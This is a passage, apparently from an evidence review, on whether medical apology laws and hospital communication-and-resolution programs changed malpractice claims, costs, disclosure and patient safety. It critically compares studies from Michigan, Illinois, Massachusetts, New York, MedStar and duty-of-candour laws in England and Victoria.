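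About the same number of people made claims, but more of them went on to sue. If the extra lawsuits came from patients who learned of an error only through an apology, total claims should have risen too. The pattern looks more like a breakdown in settlement, which Varela's model of insincere apologies predicts. It is also possible that some patients made new claims while others, satisfied by an apology, made none.

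The nonsurgeon estimates also rest on fairly few cases. About two thirds of the 3,517 claims, or roughly 2,300, went to court. If nonsurgeons faced lawsuits in proportion to their numbers, about 575 of those cases were against them, or between one and two per state each year. A few large awards could shift the average.

The payment results also changed between versions of the study. The draft reported that full laws reduced the average payment by $65,000, mostly because more claims ended with no payment. The published article reports higher payments for nonsurgeons. The two findings may not conflict, since McMichael describes the published analysis as focusing on partial laws, but they show how much the result can depend on which laws and claims researchers include. The increase in lawsuits against nonsurgeons appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the doubling of payments.

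### Why the studies differ

Because Ho and Liu's database omits unpaid claims, the same events can make an apology law look like a success in their study and a failure in the study that used an insurer's records. Suppose a state has 100 claims, of which 45 end in a payment. After an apology law passes, 10 patients who would have settled sue instead, and all 10 lose. Paid claims in Ho and Liu's database would fall from 45 to 35. The insurer's records would show the same 100 claims, with 10 more lawsuits and the legal bills for defending them.

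The studies also cover different kinds of care. Ho and Liu combine every field of medicine with dentistry, and they find that the effect on payments varies widely among fields. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi study one specialty. Both sets of results could be correct if patients in that specialty seldom know their doctor well or seldom recognize an error, but readers can't check this because the specialty is undisclosed.

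Nearly two thirds of the laws on Ho and Liu's list date from 2005 or later, but their analysis by state ends with incidents from 2007 and payments recorded by 2009. The average case took almost four years, so many cases from the years after a law passed had not finished, and the data for those years cover only the cases that finished quickly. The insurer's records include claims as patients make them, so they are considerably better for measuring whether people sue.

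The insurer's data are the better evidence about lawsuits, at least for the specialty they cover. Ho and Liu have the broader sample, and their finding that severe cases settled faster has no direct counterpart in the insurer study. But neither study provides good evidence that apology laws reduced how many people sought compensation. A 2016 review by Mello and Kachalia for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare had already concluded that the laws' "liability-reducing effects" remained undemonstrated.

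### Insurance premiums and staggered adoption

McMichael (2021), in *Insuring Apologies*, used 19 years of malpractice insurance premiums to estimate that apology laws raised premiums by 10 to 16%. That came to about $5,000 more a year for general surgeons, $1,700 for internists and $7,200 for obstetricians. Premiums reflect what insurers expect to spend on all claims, including the cost of defending those that fail.

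The increase for surgeons is surprising because the insurer study found no substantial effect on them. That study covered a different population of surgeons, perhaps a very different one, but if apologies cause trouble mainly by revealing hidden errors, general surgeons should be among the least affected.

Ho and Liu had also looked at premiums in the same three fields, from 1995 to 2005, and found almost no significant effects. They suggested that regulation makes premiums slow to respond, so a longer study might detect a change that theirs missed. But most states passed apology laws after a period of rising premiums, and legislators may have acted because doctors were complaining about the cost of insurance. If so, premiums that were already climbing would make the laws look harmful. Ho and Liu found no correlation between apology laws and several other malpractice reforms, which is somewhat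 reassuring but does not rule out this bias.

States also passed their laws at different times, which makes the laws' effects harder to estimate. A standard difference-in-differences regression partly compares states that have just adopted a law with states that adopted one earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, outcomes in the earlier states are still changing, so those states make a poor comparison group.

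Suppose a state has 100 lawsuits a year until it passes an apology law, which then reduces the number by 5 more each year. Texas passes its law in 1999 and Ohio in 2004. Between 2003 and 2005, annual lawsuits fall from 80 to 70 in Texas and from 100 to 95 in Ohio. Because Ohio's fell by 5 less, comparing the two states makes it look as if Ohio's law added 5 lawsuits, even though both laws reduced them.

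Economists developed ways to correct for this around 2020, too late for Ho and Liu's main estimates. The problem matters for those estimates because Ho and Liu themselves argue that the laws' effect changes over time, with paid claims rising at first and perhaps falling later. Their comparison of early adopters with states that never passed a law largely avoids the problem, but its long-run result depends on three observations. The problem is a particular concern in a 19-year study because most states have a law by the end, leaving few for comparison.

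### The reply that a law is not a program

A KevinMD contributor argues that the research casts doubt only on the idea that an apology by itself reduces legal risk, not on the value of apologizing. Hospital programs that combined apologies with investigation and compensation have reported fewer claims and lower costs.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi point out that the successful disclosure programs operated mostly at academic medical centers and did much more than encourage apologies, so their results don't show what an apology achieves on its own. They advise doctors not to apologize except as part of such a program. That advice conflicts with apology laws, which aim to encourage doctors to apologize whether or not they have any support.

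Apology laws don't teach doctors how to apologize. McMichael gave HealthLeaders, a trade publication, examples of doctors apologizing badly: waiting a week, sending a subordinate or apologizing by text message. He recommended that doctors explain what happened and offer some way to put it right, but in most states the law doesn't protect the explanation. According to Newswise's account of the insurer study, broader laws combined with training might work better. That is plausible, but the 2016 draft found a larger increase in lawsuits under full laws than under partial ones, so broader protection without training could lead to even more lawsuits.

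Disclosure programs don't seem to need apology laws, either. The University of Michigan began its program in 2001, ten years before the state passed an apology law. Its doctors were admitting errors to patients when everything they said could still be used in court.

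## Communication-and-resolution programs: how they work and what they did to disclosure and claims

A CRP begins as soon as a hospital learns that it may have hurt a patient, usually long before anyone mentions a lawsuit. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented case through a CRP from start to finish.

### A sponge left behind

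A 75-year-old man has emergency surgery for a blocked bowel. Three days later, a routine scan shows that the surgical team left a sponge inside him. Surgeons remove it, and an incident report alerts the hospital's leaders.

A hospital can't disclose harm that its leaders don't know about, so some programs put pressure on staff to report. The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago praised staff who reported promptly in its newsletter, but it charged clinical departments more for malpractice coverage if they failed to report an incident that hurt a patient. Kaplow and Shavell's model requires this kind of penalty for not reporting.

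The first conversation with the patient should come early, before anyone knows the full story. Illinois staff told patients only what was reasonably certain at each stage, so they would not have to retract anything later. In the sponge case, the surgeon talks to the patient alone and blames inexperienced nurses, without the hospital leaders' knowledge.

Safety staff meanwhile interview the operating room team. The team members knew the policy on counting sponges, but they explain that the operation was a late addition on a busy day and they recorded the count as correct by mistake. The leaders then judge whether the care was acceptable. If it was, the patient receives an explanation but no offer of compensation. In this case, they decide that the team could have avoided the error.

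Three of the leaders visit the patient, apologize, tell him that he deserves compensation and describe how they will prevent a repeat, with a revised counting policy, retraining for nurses and six months of audits. He thanks them, then asks what they plan to do about the nurses, who his surgeon has told him are incompetent. The leaders investigate again and learn that the two staff members responsible for the count each had more than five years' experience, and that the surgeon had interrupted them and refused a request to count again. Old files link the surgeon to three earlier cases.

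The patient accepts a financial offer without consulting a lawyer, and the leaders order a review of the surgeon's practice, behavior and health. Their original safety plan would have retrained nurses who were not the main problem. Staff had reported the surgeon before, seen nothing happen and stopped reporting. The leaders discover the real cause only because they are talking to the patient, a conversation that a hospital preparing for a lawsuit might have avoided.

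### What the hospital still pays

A hospital with a CRP still bears the cost of its errors. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) describes the program at the University of Michigan. When an investigation finds an error, the hospital admits fault and offers compensation, often sooner than a lawsuit would have forced it to. When the investigation finds no error, the hospital explains why and defends any claim vigorously. Patients can still hire a lawyer. Once the hospital has admitted the error, some lawyers charge by the hour, which costs the patient less than a share of the award.

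Individual doctors get more protection than the hospital does. Michigan generally settles in its own name, so payments there rarely lead to a report about a doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank. The hospital still keeps a claims history for everyone involved, and a CRP can expose a doctor to scrutiny from an employer, as happened to the surgeon in the sponge case. A CRP resembles a fee for reported errors for the hospital, but it may be closer to immunity for a doctor who made an honest mistake.

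### Lexington and Michigan

The Veterans Affairs medical center in Lexington, Kentucky, was the first hospital to report results from such a program, in 1999. Kachalia and colleagues' summary says that nine years after the program began, Lexington's total malpractice payments had moved from the top quarter of its peer group to the bottom quarter. But one or two large awards can change a single hospital's ranking, and a hospital that starts near the top is likely to fall somewhat by chance. Lexington also operates under a special federal law on claims against the government and treats mostly veterans, so its results may not apply to other hospitals.

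Michigan's program, which is documented in much more detail, began in July 2001 and was fully in place by February 2003. Kachalia and colleagues analyzed 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007. The table compares the years before July 2001 with a later period that starts in February 2003 for claim rates and costs, and in July 2001 for the other two rows.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
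|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Other claims per month, per 100,000 encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% (not statistically significant) |
| Liability cost per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
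| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 | −40% |

Most of the improvement came from lawsuits, which became less common and fell in average cost from about $406,000 to $228,000. The cost of other claims did not change significantly.

The health system was growing, so the rate of claims fell more than the number of claims. With July 2001 as the dividing line for all claims, the rate fell by 41%, while the number per year fell by about 24%, from roughly 106 to 80. An encounter can be a hospital stay or an outpatient visit, so if much of the growth came from routine visits, which carry less risk, the rates exaggerate the change. Similarly, the cost figures would fall if revenue grew and costs stayed the same.

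Michigan also had no comparison group, and claims against doctors were falling across the state from 2000 to 2007. In 1994 the state had limited some damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing. The best substitute for a comparison group is a forecast by the health system's actuaries, who expected its rate of claims to stay level through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25% lower, and total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the forecast. But the forecast depended on the actuaries' assumptions about what would have happened without the program.

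Without a CRP, hospitals in the University of Texas system saw improvements as large as Michigan's well-known ones, which shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded a project to introduce CRPs in the Texas system, but the hospitals never got them running. Researchers still compared the system's claims before and after the state's 2003 malpractice reform. The share that became lawsuits fell from 54% to 31%, and the average payment fell from about $291,000 to $90,000. At Michigan, the share of claims that became lawsuits fell from 37% to 21%, almost the same proportional drop, though the second figure would be 28% if every claim still open at the end of the study became a lawsuit. Michigan's malpractice reform came seven years before its CRP, so it is a less obvious explanation there than in Texas.

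### Why costs did not explode

Before these results, many hospital lawyers expected disclosure to be financially ruinous, and the arithmetic supported them. Only 2 to 3% of people hurt by medical error seek compensation, according to a 2019 article by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal research. Suppose that errors injure 1,000 patients and 30 of them win claims of $400,000 each. The hospital pays $12 million. If it instead told all 1,000 patients about the errors and paid them $75,000 each, it would pay $75 million.

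Nothing like that happened at Michigan, where the hospital paid fewer patients than before. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise doubts about whether the hospital disclosed every error. They also suggest more favorable explanations. Safety work may have prevented injuries, or an honest apology may have satisfied some patients. Lawyers may have become more willing to believe the hospital when it denied making a mistake, and its refusal to settle weak claims may have discouraged others.

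The study can't separate these explanations because the hospital did not record whether the patient or the hospital started each claim. That record would have shown whether the program was finding and paying people who did not know they had a case. Without it, lower costs could mean that the program works well or that many injured patients are still not told what happened.

### Illinois and Tennessee

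The University of Illinois called its program the "Seven Pillars" after its seven components, which include incident reporting, investigation and disclosure. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and Smith, 2016) used data from 2002 to 2014 to compare trends before and after the program began. Incident reports nearly doubled and claims halved. Legal fees, settlements and the total cost per claim also fell. The effects lasted more than seven years, which makes early enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

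Studying trends is better than comparing two averages because it can show whether claims were already falling before the program started. But it can't rule out the effects of other changes at about the same time, and the Illinois study had no control hospitals either. AHRQ adds that the hospital's self-insurance fund went from a $30 million deficit to a $40 million surplus, but its balance depends on how much the hospital pays in as well as how much it pays out.

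LeCraw and colleagues published an evaluation of a Tennessee program in 2018. InterCare's *Can communication and resolution programs prevent ED malpractice lawsuits* quotes LeCraw as saying that an apology alone resolved 43% of the cases involving errors. About 60% of the patients in that group had a lawyer and still did not want money. If these figures are right, many of those patients probably knew they could have asked for compensation, and the hospital paid nothing for a large share of its acknowledged errors, the outcome that worries Arbel and Kaplan.

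Other evidence also suggests that some patients mainly want an explanation. Researchers in the Texas project interviewed 72 patients and relatives who had experienced medical harm. Most did not intend to sue, but some felt that suing was the only reliable way to find out what had happened. The family of Michelle Malizzo Ballog, who died in 2008 after a preventable error at the University of Illinois, also wanted to know how it could have happened. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *More Hospitals Begin to Apply Lessons from Seven Pillars Process*, hospital officials surprised the family by investigating instead of leaving the question to lawyers.

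### Massachusetts, with a control group

Six Massachusetts hospitals adopted a program called CARe, for Communication, Apology and Resolution. It covered harm that was permanent, prolonged a hospital stay, or required an invasive procedure or at least three outpatient visits. If an investigation found that negligence had caused the harm, the hospital's insurer reviewed the case before anyone offered compensation.

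Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems*, followed 989 events from 2013 to 2015. Only about 89 of them (9%) met the criteria for compensation. The median payment was $75,000 and the largest was $2 million. In another 181 cases, the hospitals waived medical bills or made a smaller gesture such as a gift card, according to Stanford University's *In patient injury cases*.

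These figures help explain why hospitals could afford to be open. Reviewers decided that the care had met the proper standard in about three quarters of the cases, and that medical care had not caused the injury in about a third. Most conversations therefore gave patients an explanation but no grounds for a claim. However, the reviewers worked for the hospital or its insurer, both of which save money when a case falls outside the criteria. Mello and colleagues' figure for acceptable care is similar to those in earlier studies of medical injury, which is some reassurance that the hospitals were not simply excusing themselves.

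Only 5% of the events led to a claim or lawsuit, but this is weak evidence that the program reduced claims, because the study has no comparison group and few injured patients make claims anyway. Mello points out that the $75,000 median is a third of the 2015 national median for patients who won malpractice suits, about $225,000. However, people are more likely to sue over severe injuries, so the patients who won suits were probably hurt worse.

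A second study by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), titled *Effects of a communication-and-resolution program on hospitals' malpractice claims and costs*, compared four of the hospitals with matched hospitals that had no CRP, before and after the program began in late 2012. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes, including total liability costs, did not change significantly, and none of the four hospitals did worse.

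The Massachusetts result is the most reliable one on CRPs and liability, and it is much more modest than Michigan's. With a control group, researchers did not find declines like the halving of claims at Illinois or the 65% fall in the lawsuit rate at Michigan. The Massachusetts hospitals may have started from a better position, or the earlier declines might have happened without the programs. With only four hospitals, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Its results make a large rise in costs unlikely, at least over the four and a half years it covers. Engstrom notes that the early benefits of other liability reforms have tended to fade.

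The wider review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* does little to change these conclusions. It groups CRPs with apology laws and finds five relevant studies. Three reported fewer claims and lower costs, and a fourth was unclear on both.

### What patients heard and what hospitals offered

A study of liability can't show whether a hospital kept its promises to patients. Mello and colleagues report that the Massachusetts hospitals followed their protocol well. Five large teaching hospitals in New York City did not, and AHRQ's account of their first 125 cases shows where they stopped:

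| Step | Share of the 125 cases |
|---|---|
| Explained why the harm happened | 88% |
| Recorded telling the patient or family about the adverse event | 79% |
| Expressed sympathy without accepting responsibility | 64% |
| Apologized and accepted responsibility | 13% |

The hospitals' own reviewers decided that substandard care had injured the patient in 30 of the cases. About 16 patients heard an apology that accepted responsibility, so at least 14 of those 30 did not. The reviewers considered compensation appropriate in 9 of the 30 cases and an offer to waive medical bills in 12.

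The New York staff were apparently willing to talk about harm but reluctant to admit fault or discuss money. They feared that talk of compensation would encourage claims, and that negotiating with patients who had no lawyer might look coercive. They also mentioned that New York law did not keep apologies out of court. This is some of the best evidence that an apology law could increase disclosure, because the staff raised this concern even though their hospitals had training and a program. Michigan's program also lacked this protection in its first decade, so the obstacle can be overcome.

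Twenty of the 125 cases led to a claim or lawsuit within 12 to 15 months. In 11 of these, reviewers had found that substandard care caused the harm. If those 11 were among the 30 cases above, 37% of the patients with a strong case filed a claim or sued, compared with 9% of the others. The hospitals had offered compensation in only 3 of the 11. Based on these small numbers, a hospital that discloses an error but doesn't offer compensation may get the lawsuits that critics of disclosure predict.

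Settlements can also limit openness. In the University of Texas system, 89% of the 124 settlements that researchers examined included a nondisclosure agreement. A patient who signs one may be unable to warn anyone else, even if they know exactly what went wrong.

### Why the first hospitals did well

The hospitals that started CRPs early were unusual. *Communication-and-resolution programs* (2014), a study of six early adopters, found that participants credited their success partly to a strong internal champion and to heavy investment in winning over skeptical clinicians. Such energetic leaders tend to change other things too. Michigan, for example, linked its investigations to peer review and quality improvement in 2002, nine months after the program began.

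This creates a selection problem. Suppose a determined new safety chief reorganizes the operating rooms and starts a CRP in the same year, and claims then fall by 40%. The CRP might account for all of the fall or none of it, and another hospital that copied only the CRP might not see the same result. Matched controls help account for trends that affect every hospital in a state, but hospitals are hard to match on how committed their leaders are.

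Early adopters also had an unusual financial structure. Michigan employs most of its doctors and insures them through its own company, so a single organization decides whether to admit fault and pays if it does. At many community hospitals, the doctors have separate insurers, and each insurer gains if another party takes the blame. AHRQ paid the Illinois team to test whether the Seven Pillars would work at ten community hospitals around Chicago. The staff valued the training, but risk managers were already busy and received no extra money. The team got only a few months of liability data from some hospitals and could report no results.

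The researchers also often have ties to the programs. One author of the Michigan study worked in the health system's risk management department. The senior author of the 2017 Massachusetts study had been a senior vice president at one of the hospitals. Insiders know how the programs operate and can get data that outsiders can't, but they also have reasons to hope for good results.

### Uneven adoption up to 2026

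The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them to tell patients about unexpected outcomes since 2001. *The power and pain of words* describes this requirement and later efforts to spread disclosure, including a toolkit AHRQ published in 2016. Engstrom put the number of hospitals and health care organizations with CRPs at just over 200 in 2019.

AHRQ has since commissioned a rapid review of the programs, *Making healthcare safer IV* (Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). Its authors include Kachalia, who worked on the Michigan and Massachusetts studies, and Gallagher, a leading advocate of CRPs. Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues write in *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025) that most organizations appear to have no CRP and that those with one may not use it consistently. They know of no organization that measures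 its program comprehensively. Many of those that measure anything keep the results in spreadsheets, because their safety software wasn't designed for the job. Some hospitals also worry that a count of harmful events would damage their reputation or help plaintiffs' lawyers.

In May 2026, a Medicare measure required more than 5,000 accredited facilities to state for the first time whether they had a formal CRP, according to UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026). The measure also asks hospitals whether they track the program with standard metrics. Gallagher told UW Medicine that most hospitals with a program were "flying blind" about how well it worked, and that some might be content to check the box. Benjamin and Gallagher have the same concern about legal mandates. A hospital in New York could have truthfully reported that it had a CRP while seldom accepting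 responsibility for an error.

### Requiring disclosure by law

Since 2014, National Health Service hospitals in England have had a statutory duty of candour. When an incident appears to have caused moderate harm or worse, or could do so later, the hospital must tell the patient, apologize and explain what it will do to prevent a recurrence.

Forcing doctors to disclose errors should affect care differently from protecting those who do. In the doctor example, where half of all errors are discovered, staying silent costs 50 on average, so a doctor who must pay the full penalty of 100 after admitting an error will say nothing. If the law adds a fine of 100 for concealment, silence costs 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 on average, and the doctor may as well report. An error now costs the doctor 100 instead of 50, so the doctor has more reason to be careful. But if an error has only a 10% chance of discovery,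 the fine must be 900 to have the same effect. A duty of candour, like a fee, is therefore weakest where errors are least likely to be discovered.

Liability gives hospitals in England plenty of reason to hesitate before disclosing errors. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that compensation and claims management cost £2.2 billion in 2020–21, including £600 million in legal costs. It also reports that only about 4% of people who suffer a harmful incident make a claim, and concludes that claims could still grow. The statutory duty of candour also seems to have left many people confused. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that 40% of respondents thought the duty's purpose was clear and well understood.

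A British bill would nevertheless extend the idea beyond health care by requiring public officials to tell the truth about public tragedies, even if doing so damages their reputations (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It is informally called the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 soccer fans. Police later covered up their own mistakes in the disaster. The House of Commons backed the bill in July 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords (Civil Service World, 2026, *Duty of candour*).

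In 2022, the Australian state of Victoria began requiring health services to disclose serious adverse events. The service must give the patient or family a written account of the facts, an apology, and a description of its response and the steps it is taking to prevent the event from happening again. The same law protects the service's internal review of the event, to encourage frank discussion.

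Harrison, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia*, surveyed 170 health workers about the law's first two years. Of those who answered each question, 78% believed their organization met the law's requirements, 53% said they had changed how they responded to serious events, and only 38% thought incident reporting had improved. These figures are probably too optimistic, because participants volunteered and nearly half were managers, who gave more favorable answers than other staff.

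Patients and relatives gave a less favourable account. Adams, Bowditch and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, surveyed 72 members of the public, 34 of whom reported an adverse event in their own care or a relative's. Half of the 34 said that staff had not been open about it, and 18 of the 33 who answered said that no meeting had followed. This doesn't prove that hospitals were breaking the law, because the duty does not cover minor incidents and only 18 of the 34 described the harm as major or severe. But 21 of the 34 had noticed the incident before any staff member or relative did, so most did not first learn of it from the hospital.

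## Whether patients were harmed less often after either reform

Researchers know much more about lawsuits after these reforms than about injuries. Only one study appears to have examined a patient outcome after apology laws, and it estimated that deaths after a heart attack rose slightly. Hospitals with CRPs have reported many safety improvements, but they have mostly counted incident reports and new precautions, not injured patients. Only one health system reported a large fall in serious events, and it had no comparison group. There is therefore no reliable evidence that either reform made patients safer, and only weak evidence that apology laws made them less safe.

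### Heart attacks under apology laws

McMichael studied whether apology laws reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. He used records of patients treated for a heart attack from 1999 to 2011, drawn from a national database that samples about 1,000 hospitals a year. The records covered about 1.65 million hospital stays, roughly a quarter of all heart attacks in the participating states.

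Heart attacks suit this test because doctors can often choose whether to rely on drugs, open the blocked artery from inside (angioplasty) or route blood around it (bypass surgery). A doctor who worries less about lawsuits should be more willing to rely on drugs. The doctor may also be more willing to choose bypass surgery over angioplasty, because bypass surgery may carry more legal risk.

McMichael used difference-in-differences and adjusted for patients' age, sex, insurance and other illnesses, the type of hospital, and other malpractice reforms. The table shows his estimates for apology laws of either kind, next to the two opposing sets of predictions he tested.

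| Outcome | Prediction if the laws reduce legal risk | Prediction if they increase it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty or bypass surgery | Less | More | −0.4 percentage points (not significant) |
| Angioplasty | Less | More | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Bypass surgery | More | Less | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Cost of the stay | Lower | Higher | +1.0% (not significant) |
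| Length of stay | Shorter | Longer | +2.7% (significant at the 1% level) |
| Death | Less | More | +0.2 points (significant only at the 10% level) |

Doctors' choice of treatment barely changed. About 45.5% of patients had angioplasty or bypass surgery, and that share changed by only 0.4 points. Full laws appeared to increase the share who had bypass surgery by about 1 point, but the effect disappeared when McMichael allowed each state its own trend. The apparent increase was also larger for patients with three or four blocked arteries, whose doctors have little choice of treatment, than for those with one or two.

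The increase in length of stay is the study's most solid result. The average stay was 5.3 days, so a 2.7% increase is about three and a half hours. The estimate was still 2.0% after McMichael allowed for state trends, and stays lengthened after the laws passed but not before. The increase is small, though, compared with the fall of nearly a day in the average stay over the period.

### How strong the evidence on deaths is

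About 6.8% of the patients died. An increase of 0.2 percentage points would mean 2 more deaths per 1,000 patients, or about 3% more than before. When McMichael separated the two kinds of law, he estimated an increase of 0.4 points under full laws, again significant only at the 10% level. His estimate for partial laws was an increase of 0.2 points, which was not significant.

A result is significant at the 10% level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 10% of the time. Researchers usually require 5%. McMichael also tested six outcomes. If the laws had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would pass the 10% test.

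McMichael reports that the finding on deaths survived further checks, but one of those checks gives more reason to doubt it. After he allowed for state trends, the estimate for partial laws fell to zero, and the estimate for both kinds of law together was no longer significant. The estimate for full laws rose from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points and became significant at the 1% level. Taken literally, this means that about one in every 90 heart attack patients died because of full laws, and it is hard to see how a rule of evidence could have that effect.

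The estimate for full laws also depends on only five states, all of which passed them between 2003 and 2006. If heart care got worse in a few of those states in those years for some other reason, the estimate would include the resulting deaths as an effect of the laws. When so few states change their laws, the usual statistical formulas tend to make estimates look more precise than they are.

Another problem is that the database records only deaths in the hospital. If a law keeps patients there longer, some who would have died at home will die in the hospital instead. But this probably explains little of the increase. If 1 in 500 patients died within a day of going home, keeping everyone three and a half hours longer would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the hospital death rate.

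### Whether the deaths came from errors

Even if the laws did increase deaths, the study would not show that doctors made more errors. Most heart attack patients who die in the hospital die of the heart attack. If errors caused 5% of these deaths, they would account for 0.34 points of the 6.8% death rate. Fatal errors would then have to increase by almost 60% to add 0.2 points to that rate, and more than quadruple to add 1.1 points.

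The same arithmetic makes the study a poor test of whether apology laws prevent errors. If a law cut fatal errors by 10%, the death rate would fall by only 0.03 points. McMichael's estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 points, so the study could not detect a benefit that small, or an equally small harm. It does make a substantial fall in overall heart attack deaths unlikely.

McMichael attributes the longer stays to defensive medicine. If clumsy apologies increase doctors' legal risk, as he argues, doctors may keep patients in the hospital longer as a precaution. He rejects the idea that longer stays might mean better care because deaths rose.

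Defensive medicine doesn't easily explain the deaths, though. Extra days in a hospital can expose patients to infections and errors, but a few extra hours would rarely be fatal. The prediction that deaths would rise comes from research that found caps on malpractice damages reduced deaths. McMichael reasons that if apology laws increase legal risk, they should have the opposite effect.

Moral hazard fits the combination of longer stays and more deaths somewhat better than defensive medicine does, because careless treatment causes complications that keep some patients in the hospital longer and kill others. McMichael acknowledges that apology laws could lead to poor care if they weaken deterrence. For that to happen, the laws would have to reduce doctors' legal risk, but he argues that they increase it. If moral hazard is the cause, wrong doses and surgical injuries should become more common,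 whereas defensive medicine should lead doctors to order more tests, and errors could stay the same or fall. The database lists up to 15 additional diagnoses for each patient, but McMichael used them to adjust for how sick patients were, not to look for complications.

Both explanations assume that the laws changed what doctors said or expected, but the hospital records contain no information about apologies. McMichael notes that state medical societies tell their members about new apology laws, but his example, a 2013 announcement in Pennsylvania, came two years after his data end.

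### Safety improvements at hospitals with CRPs

CRPs can make care safer more directly than apology laws can because they require hospitals to investigate. Hickson and colleagues argue that these investigations are more likely to expose dangers than traditional responses are, since they focus on safety and needn't wait for a lawsuit to end. There is fairly good evidence that hospitals find things to improve.

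In the Massachusetts program, investigations led to new labels for high-risk drugs, color-coded socks for patients likely to fall, radio tags for surgical sponges and a checklist for breech births, according to Stanford University. Of the 989 events in the program, 929 came from reports of adverse events and only 60 entered because a patient planned to sue, so a hospital that investigated only threatened lawsuits would have missed most of the chances to learn.

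*Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) reports that the hospitals identified steps to improve safety in 55 of their 125 cases (44%). Reviewers decided that substandard care had caused harm in only 30 cases, so in at least 25 of the 55, the patient would not have had a strong claim.

None of these figures shows that fewer patients were hurt. A radio tag can prevent a team from leaving a sponge inside a patient, but colored socks help only if someone responds to them. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a 2025 study of the views of health service staff in Australia and elsewhere, reports that current incident reviews don't effectively reduce preventable harm. It describes poor reporting systems and a long-standing culture of blame as obstacles. A CRP might remove some of the blame, but staff could still choose weak remedies.

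The federal evaluation of the Illinois program also uses increased activity as evidence of safety. AHRQ says the data suggest a significant effect on patient safety, but the figures it gives are increases of 52% in incident reports, 96% in peer reviews and 91% in consultations with patients. These increases could lead to safer care, but they could also result from more patients being hurt.

AHRQ did fund projects that measured injuries, mostly in childbirth. At 14 hospitals run by or working with Fairview Health Services, staff adopted three standard procedures for deliveries. The share of deliveries with an adverse event fell significantly at these hospitals from 2010 to 2012, while it rose significantly at eight comparison hospitals. Three other safety measures showed no significant effect. This is better evidence about harm than any CRP has produced, but the project tested changes in how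 staff delivered babies rather than in how they disclosed errors.

Another project, at five hospitals run by Ascension Health, combined both approaches. It taught staff a standard way to respond when a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth and trained them in disclosure. Injuries from this complication fell by half, while reports of adverse events in labor and delivery nearly doubled, from 43 to 84 per 1,000 births. But the project had no comparison hospitals, and the new delivery procedure is a more obvious cause of the drop in injuries than the disclosure training.

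Hospitals can also learn from errors without protecting the people who disclose them. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes research on safety guidelines developed from past malpractice cases. After new safety measures in anesthesia, deaths fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000. Many other things in anesthesia may have changed over the same period, so the whole drop can't be credited to the guidelines. Still, lawsuits gave doctors some of the information that supporters of CRPs hope to get from openness.

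### Fewer serious events at MedStar

The most encouraging result comes from MedStar Health, a community health system that introduced a CRP at ten hospitals in April 2014. Mayer (2018), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, reported that serious safety events had fallen by 44% by June 2017, even though the hospitals' clinical activity had grown by 30%. Incident reports rose from a low of 968 a month in the year before the program to 2,500 a month.

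If the 44% drop was in the number of events, the rate per patient fell by about 57%, because the hospitals were treating more people. If the drop was in the rate, the number of events fell by about 27%. Either would be a large improvement and an unusual one, since the inspector general's reviewers found that harm to Medicare patients nationally hardly changed between 2008 and 2018.

The fall in serious events is more striking because reports more than doubled, which would normally make such events look more common. But staff may have mostly added reports of minor incidents and near misses, while the serious events were already well known.

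Mayer, who worked in quality and safety at MedStar, reported his results in a brief conference abstract. He does not say who decided which events were serious or whether the definition stayed the same. A health system that has announced a major safety program may become slower to label an event serious, even without dishonesty. Reviewers who didn't know the date of each case could have checked for this.

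MedStar also changed more than its response to harm. Its program drew on human factors, the study of how to design work so that people make fewer mistakes, and on methods from industries that do dangerous work with few accidents. Those changes could have prevented injuries even if doctors had disclosed no more errors than before.

In the same conference proceedings, McDonald, who helped lead the Illinois program and later worked at MedStar, wrote that the evidence "is clear" that openness reduces liability while improving safety. But he said the first improvement all the early programs saw was an increase in incident reports, which doesn't show that care became safer.

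### Fewer tests for chest pain in Chicago

A CRP could also affect patients who never suffer an injury, by making doctors less afraid of lawsuits. Helmchen, McDonald and Lambert (2016) tested this in *Changes in Physician Practice Patterns after Implementation of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*. They compared chest pain patients at the University of Illinois hospital with those at other hospitals in Cook County, where juries have a reputation for favoring people who sue. The study covered 140,347 hospital stays from 2002 to 2009, before and after the University of Illinois program began in 2006.

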